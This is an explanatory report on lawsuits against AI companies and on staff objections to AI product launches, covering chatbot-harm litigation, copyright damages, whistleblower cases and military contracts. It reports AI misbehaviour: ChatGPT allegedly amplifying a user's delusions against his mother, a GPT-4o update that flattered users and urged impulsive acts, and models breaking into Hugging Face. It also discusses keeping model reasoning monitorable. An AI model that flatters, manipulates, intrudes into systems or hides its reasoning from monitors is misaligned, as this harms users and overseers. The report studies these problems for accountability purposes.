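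Some of the newer cases concern harm to people who were not using ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). His estate is also suing, and OpenAI failed to stop that case in April 2026 (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

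In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Conway had allowed a product claim over a chatbot in Florida, but her ruling does not bind other judges. The victims' lawyers amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them again (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

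In lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If it wins this argument, future victims will have less chance of compensation and AI companies will have less reason to take precautions. If it loses, the ruling would affect every chatbot developer.

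State governments can avoid some of the difficulties that families face. For example, a state that proves deception may not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida sued OpenAI in June, eight other states in October and Oregon in November. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion, plus a penalty for each wilful violation.

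California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of testing experimental models without the necessary protections, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that all the main AI laboratories face. The case could make companies more careful about models they have not released, but California, too, sued after the harm had happened.

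One woman got a court to act before the harm she feared. She told a California court in April 2026 that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan violence. Four days after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until the next hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order preserved an existing correction. It did not change ChatGPT for anyone else. To stop a product's launch, a claimant would have to identify the danger just as clearly before anyone had used the product.

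### Why authors won $1.5 billion from Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books without permission to develop Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train a model on books it had bought, but that it had acted unlawfully by downloading more than 7 million pirated copies to build a library. In July he let the authors sue on behalf of others whose books were in two of the pirate collections.

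Copyright law gave them an advantage that the Raines do not have. An owner who has registered a work in time can claim statutory damages, an amount that the law sets, without proving any financial loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum is $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The class covered about 482,000 books:

482,000 × $750 = about $362 million

482,000 × $150,000 = about $72 billion

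A trial could therefore have cost Anthropic many times the $13 billion it raised from investors in September 2025. That month it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, less than three months after Alsup's ruling on the pirated copies.

The authors' claims met the deterrence condition unusually well. The law already specified damages for each violation, lists of the pirated files helped show which books Anthropic had copied, and the class action combined claims that few authors could have afforded to bring alone. In a suicide case, by contrast, lawyers have to argue about what caused each death and how much the damages should be.

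But the settlement did little to correct Anthropic's product decisions. The company agreed to destroy the pirated files and did not have to withdraw any version of Claude. It had already started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. The settlement probably affects other developers mainly by making them avoid pirated collections, since Alsup had accepted training on purchased books.

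The prospect of copyright claims may also help explain a difference in OpenAI's rules. Wan's parents point out that the company's published rules for its models treat the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm limit but let users override some of the guidance on medical advice. The Raines make a similar allegation about blocking technology. OpenAI may have acted where the legal risk was clearest, but a rule against copying a book is also easier to write than one that separates dangerous medical advice from useful information.

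Legislators can also set minimum damages for other harms. California's law on companion chatbots requires companies, among other things, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and lets a person injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 for each one. This is much less than the value of a life, but the claimant does not have to prove how much money the violation cost.

### What courts uncover and settlements conceal

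After a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process American lawyers call discovery. It can reveal whether staff warned about a danger, when executives heard of it and why they went ahead. Victims rarely know these things when they sue.

Judges have ordered OpenAI to disclose a great deal of evidence in copyright cases. In January 2026, a federal judge confirmed that it must give news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). In May, another judge ordered it to hand over testimony by Altman and Greg Brockman from Elon Musk's lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026). Evidence from one case can therefore help people in another, even if the first claimant loses, as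 Musk did.

Documents that a company gives the other side in a lawsuit may not become public. Judges often let companies mark them as confidential, and the public may then see them only if lawyers use them at trial or persuade the judge to release them. A settlement before trial can keep them hidden.

General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Brooke Melton died in one of these cars in 2010. Her parents' lawyers discovered that the company had changed the switch in later cars without changing its part number, which made the defect harder to trace. General Motors settled with the family confidentially in September 2013 but did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

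The lawsuit helped expose the defect, but confidential settlements had let other drivers keep using the cars without knowing about it. The same could happen with a chatbot. A grieving family may reasonably agree to stay silent in return for more money or a quicker end to the case, even if the evidence would help other parents, and the company can then deal with the next family as though the danger were new.

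Florida tries to limit this practice with a law that forbids courts to conceal a public hazard and makes agreements that do so unenforceable. It is unclear whether a chatbot would count as a public hazard, or how far the law would affect a case in federal court, where Garcia sued. State governments have less reason than families to agree to secrecy, because officials usually want to publicise what they win. The states' cases against OpenAI may therefore reveal more than the families' cases, if they get far enough.

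Internal warnings can also make a lawsuit more expensive. Jurors who learn that executives ignored a warning may award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victim. This gives managers a stronger reason to act on engineers' warnings, but it may also lead them to discourage engineers from putting warnings in writing.

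## What happened when staff objected to a product

Leaks, court papers and one company's apology since 2023 show that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all went ahead with products that some of their staff had warned were unready or unsafe. Staff who opposed military contracts had more success, at least for a few years.

### What gives staff leverage

Besides threatening to leave, employees with scarce skills and early knowledge of a product's faults can refuse to work on it.

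Belfield uses the idea of a "veto player", a person or group who must agree before a change can happen, to explain the power to refuse. In 2018 the US government and several technology executives wanted AI companies to do more military work. They seem to have assumed that only they had to agree, but the work also needed engineers, many of whom refused.

Refusing to work on a product is effective only while the company still needs the objectors' labour. An engineer can decline to write software that analyses drone footage, but she has much less work to withhold if the army buys access to a general-purpose model her company has already built. Safety testers have the same difficulty, because by the time they find a fault their colleagues have finished most of the product.

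Companies can also limit what staff know and whom they can tell. At Google, teams working on new AI features kept their plans from other employees, and managers restricted the mailing lists where people had voiced doubts, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a republished Bloomberg investigation. Google wanted to make the discussions less toxic, but several employees thought it was policing their speech. Objectors may also fear for their jobs. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three people publicly disputed OpenAI's statements in October 2026 about why it had dismissed them.

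Rakova and colleagues discussed their interviews at a workshop, where participants recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a product. The participants also recommended coordinating internal and external pressure. None of the people who objected to the four launches described next is known to have had a veto, and outside pressure came mostly after the launch.

### The ChatGPT update that "felt" slightly off

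On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

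Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model and judge its behaviour, an exercise it calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It had to weigh a few subjective judgements against the good results, and it chose to launch.

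OpenAI says that none of these testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But in November 2025 the New York Times cited sources who said that the staff responsible for the model's behaviour had discussed the sycophancy before the launch, and that good test results had outweighed their concern. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it admitted. Both accounts agree that staff noticed something wrong and that OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

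The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and many of them posted examples of the model's absurd flattery over the weekend. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a lot of people.

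OpenAI corrected the update quickly partly because it still had the old version and lost little by going back to it. It is hard to say how much the rollback protected people. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, so his parents' allegations about GPT-4o concern earlier versions, which the rollback did not fix.

OpenAI also promised to start treating problems such as deception and an unhealthy personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and users liked the model. Under that rule, the testers' unease might have stopped the April update. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI follows the rule, because they do not see the updates it blocks.

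### Why Google launched Bard anyway

The objections to Bard, Google's first public rival to ChatGPT, were much more specific. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. Another employee found that Bard, when asked how to land a plane, regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A third thought its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

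Members of Google's responsible innovation group, who reviewed products for ethical risks, also objected. In March, they said in an evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Their head, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to Insurance Journal. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with better safeguards and disclaimers. Her statement confirms that the objection reached senior managers before they released Bard that month.

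The safeguards may have been a small concession to the reviewers. Google probably didn't choose the word "experimental" to satisfy them, because its leaders had decided in December that the public might forgive faults in new AI products if the company called them experiments.

Google's leaders responded to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 by declaring a "code red". Gennai then told her group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Ethics staff said managers had told them not to get in the way of new AI products.

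The same shift may have outlasted Bard's launch. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, a former Google employee said that the company's risk assessments had begun to cover harm to the business instead of harm to users. This is one unnamed person's account, and Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

Some Google employees thought the company had tested Bard enough and that the chatbot was safer than its competitors. Nobody is publicly known to have crashed a plane or had a diving accident after following Bard's advice, so the reviewers may have overestimated the danger, or Google may have been lucky. But according to its own employees, Google accepted more risk because of a competitor, which fits the view that pressure favours release.

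### Three months of warnings about Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's Copilot Designer in his spare time, though he did not work on it. The tool makes images from written descriptions, and he found that it produced violent and sexual ones, sometimes in response to harmless requests. When he typed "car accident", for example, some of the images included a sexually objectified woman.

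In December 2023 Jones reported the problem internally and asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer. The company refused and told him to contact OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the tool used. He did, and then published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Jones says Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). He also spoke to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and Copilot Designer's managers, and approached US senators.

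On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, and the press reported on his letters. By 8 March the tool was blocking some of the prompts he had complained about, such as "pro choice", and refusing to generate images of children with assault rifles. But Microsoft did not withdraw the tool, and The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) noted that it still produced violent car crashes and pictures of Disney characters.

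Microsoft said it had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels". It also said it constantly adjusted its filters, so some of the changes may already have been on the way. But the timing makes it more likely that the publicity prompted the changes, since three months of internal objections had led to no comparable fix that Jones or the press knew of.

Cost does not easily explain the delay. Jones said that ChatGPT, which used the same model, already had safeguards that prevented many of these images. Microsoft could presumably have copied some of those safeguards without giving up the product, but it did not hurry to fix the problem until outsiders were watching.

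### What Meta's safety staff said about romantic chatbots

The evidence about Meta comes mainly from New Mexico's lawsuit against the company over harm to children. In January 2026, internal messages about Meta's chatbot companions became public in court papers. Meta was developing characters that users could talk to on Instagram and its other services, including some that could flirt.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, who led Meta's child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of safety, agreed. Reuters reported other messages in which safety staff also worried about romantic conversations with minors and pushed for a control to let parents turn the chatbots off.

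Mark Zuckerberg accepted some of this. According to notes from February 2024, he thought the chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. But he wanted less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed. An employee wrote in March that the managers in charge of the chatbots had refused the parental control and described this as Zuckerberg's decision. Meta says that New Mexico chose the documents selectively and that they show him protecting younger users.

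In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed those passages after the reporters asked about them. Two weeks later, amid a Senate inquiry, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers. In October it announced parental controls, about 19 months after rejecting them. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial began, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its chatbot characters until it had built a new version.

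Teenagers therefore kept their access for about two years after the first documented objections. But the messages show that staff obtained two restrictions early on, without help from journalists or courts. People outside Meta know about these partial successes only because the state sued.

### How long Google's weapons pledge lasted

Employees have objected to military customers more openly, and for longer, than to any chatbot, so it is possible to see whether their victories lasted.

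Project Maven, a US military programme, used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, pledging not to design AI for weapons. In October, it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud-computing contract.

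This was a quick and substantial correction, and Belfield credits it with disrupting the relationship between the US military and technology companies. But Project Maven continued, and other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. Belfield argues that Palantir has less to fear from public opinion because it relies on large clients.

Google soon returned to military work, and by the end of 2022 it had won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025, six years and eight months after making the pledge, it removed the passages on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who had said in 2019 that AI researchers had "a lot of power", was one of the two executives who announced the change. They wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national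 security.

A contract with a customer is harder to drop than a company's own pledge, and it can make a product decision almost impossible to correct. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract worth $1.2 billion. Israeli officials said at the time that the terms prevented the companies from shutting down services because of a boycott or refusing to serve particular government bodies. In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that the companies also could not suspend Israel's access for breaking their usual rules on customer use. Google has denied that the work involves weapons or intelligence services.

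Hundreds of Google and Amazon employees signed a letter against the Nimbus contract in 2021. Pi and colleagues cite the case as an example of how groups of employees often object before any immediate harm has happened. But the companies had already signed the contract when the employees objected. Google kept the contract, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices.

Microsoft had more freedom to act. By August 2025, some of its employees had campaigned for more than a year against its sales to the Israeli military. That month, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services because the unit had breached the company's rules against mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited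 the Guardian's reporting. The staff campaign had made the subject harder to ignore, but the company acted when it had evidence of a specific breach and a contract that let it respond.

### Protests over the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI asked their own companies in an open letter to keep to the same limits.

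On 27 February, after the government had moved to cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified military use. OpenAI said the agreement respected both limits, but critics, including some of its staff, thought the wording was too weak. Three days later Sam Altman announced an amendment that barred the intentional surveillance of Americans. He admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

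The amendment reduced a risk that staff had named, at least on paper, and it came unusually fast. But customers were complaining too, and many had deleted ChatGPT or switched to Claude that weekend. OpenAI kept the contract, and outsiders cannot see how the military uses a model on a classified network. Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over the agreement after the amendment.

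In April, hundreds of Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon that week. In 2018, a similar letter had led Google to end a contract within months.

Eight years later, Google no longer had a pledge that employees could accuse it of breaking. Rivals were now willing to do the work, and the government had just shown that it would punish a company that refused. The military also wanted access to Gemini, which Google had already built, so the work depended much less on the goodwill of particular engineers. Installing a model on a classified network still takes skilled people, but far fewer than building a new one.

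### A victory that changed no product

OpenAI's employees had a clearer success in a dispute about political funding. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that includes a super PAC, an American fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network opposes much of the state regulation that safety researchers favour, though it says it supports federal rules. It spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York politician who had co-written an AI safety law and who narrowly lost his race for Congress.

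In May 2026, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's relationship with the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group represented its views, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct the fund or know about its operations.

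Some employees welcomed the statement, but Transformer found reasons to doubt how separate the company and the fund were. Lehane had advised on setting up the fund. The head of an affiliated group had described OpenAI as one of his funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and the fund denied that the company had given any money.

The dispute continued, and *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that by July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports stricter safety rules. This was less than 1% of the $25 million the Brockmans had already given to Leading the Future, so it could hardly have forced Brockman to reconsider. The company's need to keep its staff gave them a better argument.

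In October, Lovely (2026) published *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, an account based on internal messages. Employees had warned that the fund was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to an Arabic summary of the messages in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026). Brockman decided not to pay the remaining $25 million and said he regretted how the fund's activities had affected the company.

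OpenAI gave up little with this concession, since the money was Brockman's and no product depended on it. It may still affect products later. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from some lawsuits, and employees had said they were disappointed. The company then dropped its support and endorsed a much stricter bill, which passed. If staff helped bring this about, they preserved some of the legal risk that gives AI companies a reason to be careful. Transformer reports that the change followed the employees' objections but does not show that the objections caused it.

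### Which objections succeeded

| Dispute | What the company did at first | Later change | Time to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Launched | Restored the old version | 3 days after full release |
| Bard, 2023 | Launched as an "experiment" | No withdrawal | None |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Kept it on sale | Blocked some prompts | 3 months after the objection, 2 days after the public letters |
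| Meta's companions, 2024–26 | Accepted two limits, refused parental controls | Suspended teenagers' access | About 2 years |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Defended the contract | Did not renew it | About 2 months after the letter |
| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Kept the contract | None known | None |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Signed | Added a limit on surveillance | 3 days |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Reportedly signed | None known | None |
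| OpenAI's political fund dispute, 2026 | Called the donation personal | Brockman withheld $25 million | By October, about 5 months after the May meeting |

The number of people involved does not explain which objections led to changes. Thousands of people saw the plea to stop Bard, and it failed, while one engineer got some of Copilot Designer's prompts blocked. Seniority does not explain it either, since Meta's objectors included its head of safety.

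Publicity made more difference. Most of the changes in the table followed news coverage or complaints from users, which fits the view that companies yield to visible crises. But publicity did not end Project Nimbus or keep Google from signing with the Pentagon. In those cases the company would have had to break a contract or refuse a powerful customer, whereas OpenAI could restore an old model in about a day. OpenAI also had little to lose by giving in to the objections to ChatGPT's adult mode.

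Project Maven is the main exception, because Google gave up a contract that it hoped would lead to much more military business. Its employees were in a strong position because the company needed their labour for the project and depended on the public's good opinion, and refusing the work did not yet look like conceding to a rival. Few objectors since then have had all of these advantages. The dispute over the political fund suggests that threatening to leave still gives staff influence, especially when a nearby competitor has a better reputation for safety.

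None of the four objections to chatbots and image tools stopped a launch. However, the sample leans towards failed objections, because staff who persuade their manager have less reason to talk to a journalist than staff whose warnings are ignored. These cases therefore don't establish that such objections never stop a launch.

To illustrate with invented numbers of hidden cases, if employees had quietly stopped four other products, the success rate of objections would rise from zero out of four to four out of eight, or 50%. If another 12 objections had also failed and nobody had leaked them, the rate would be four out of 20, or 20%.

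Google provides the best evidence that staff objections can succeed out of public view. The company had no consumer chatbot like ChatGPT before ChatGPT appeared, and employees told Bloomberg that ethical concerns were one reason. Even Google's engineers struggled to get access to its most advanced models. The company may also have wanted to protect its search business, so the delay can't be credited to its reviewers alone. Still, they seem to have helped delay a risky kind of product for years, without a scandal, until a competitor released one.

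Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google and wanted the company to release it. Managers refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where Sewell Setzer later became attached to a chatbot.

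## What it costs employees to object, and what protects them

An employee who objects to a product may lose her job, her shares or her colleagues' goodwill. If she is unwilling to risk that, she will keep quiet, and the company will release the product without having to consider what she knows.

The hit rate does not reveal this silence, because it counts only decisions that somebody contested. Suppose that staff at Alder, the fictional AI company, notice 20 dangerous flaws in a year and report 16, and managers fix eight of those. Alder then dismisses an outspoken engineer. The next year staff notice another 20 flaws but report only six, and managers fix three. The hit rate is 50% in both years, but the number of noticed flaws left unfixed rises from 12 in the first year to 17 in the second.

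Objecting is riskier for some employees than for others. A famous researcher may find a new job within days, while an engineer on a US H-1B visa usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the unvested shares. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose their vested shares too.

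### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He later said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

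The news site Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. The signature does not prove that he had read the provision, but he was responsible for what he signed. Todor Markov, another former researcher, later told a court that the episode had convinced him that Altman "had directly lied to employees", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

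Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. The company gave up little by doing so, since it said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. But the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, and nobody knows how many former employees held back a warning because of it. The ban on mentioning the agreement also helped keep the practice out of the news until someone was willing to risk losing a large amount of money.

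In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US securities regulator to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, including Kokotajlo, had already asked all AI companies to give up agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

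On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and two of them had helped investigate how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

All three had worked on keeping AI models "monitorable". Many models write intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged developers to preserve this ability. By August 2026, Balesni was asking colleagues to support an agreement between companies not to build models that hide their steps. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist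 of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted app. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

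| Question | The researchers' answer | OpenAI's answer | What remains private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they leak Astra's design? | No, and Greenblatt also denies leaking it | It suspected them, but has not publicly named a source | The findings of the investigation |
| Were their outside contacts improper? | They were part of their work, and senior people knew of them | The three broke clear rules on sensitive information, and Signal was not an approved channel | The messages, and what information OpenAI means |
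| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She opened one message by mistake, reported it, and had asked to lose her access | The access itself was not a problem | What the problem was |
| Why did they lose their jobs? | They believe they had put safety ahead of the company's interests | A breach of trust, not their safety concerns | Any written explanation, which the three say they never received |

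On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to honour its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety experts. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

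OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with the recommendations. It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but did not describe it.

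The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. They could have hidden a leak, but Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI says the use of Signal was not its only reason for the dismissals. The company may also have legal reasons for saying little about former employees. People outside OpenAI don't know why it dismissed them.

The effect on colleagues depends only partly on which account is true. They know that three outspoken people lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, but they may not know which conversations were not allowed. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in the dispute and has not named them, though frightened employees are unlikely to want to be named.

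OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the executive who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, and says her objection had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case, and that this alone discourages remaining employees from objecting.

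The October dismissals soon drew a response from Congress. At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep some of OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI did not have to comply, though the letter could embarrass it.

OpenAI also went ahead with a trial in which researchers from Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, the auditors will still see test results and logs, but may not hear the doubts of the people who produced them.

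### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon trained AI models at OpenAI for about three years before moving to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. He became alarmed by how fast the models were improving, and then by METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he told his bosses about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but decided even this would make him "complicit in the race".

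In September Coxon resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on controlling AI, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is also evidence about the consequences of objecting, since he made it under his own name while still working there.

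Coxon quit Anthropic and explained his reasons to millions of people, who had more cause to believe him because he was giving up a well-paid job. He had worked there for only about four months, so he probably gave up most of his shares too. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets, only what AI researchers say to one another in private (Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*).

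Within days, Dario Amodei, Altman and other executives called for slower development, and shares in AI companies fell. By then, senators were debating a law that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In October, Coxon testified to New York City Council, whose speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered its own AI bills (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

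Coxon was only part of the cause. METR's report had appeared less than two weeks before he resigned, and a network of safety researchers quickly spread his post. His critics see the resignation as part of a campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in the safety community for advice.

His warning was also about the whole industry, so there was no single product decision for Anthropic to correct. A general warning is safer to give because it need not contain anything confidential. An employee who wants to stop one launch usually has to say what is wrong with the product, which the company may consider confidential.

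### Whom the law protects

American employers can dismiss most people for almost any reason, but whistleblower laws make some exceptions. California has long protected employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a superior. Federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer for the same purpose. Neither law does much for an employee who objects to a product that is dangerous but legal.

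A confidentiality agreement can be a serious obstacle to employees who want to speak out. Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking one when he revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. His disclosures led to several federal inquiries.

Three newer sets of rules deal with AI more directly. The California law SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress. The EU's AI Act relies on the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019.

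| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not passed | In force for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
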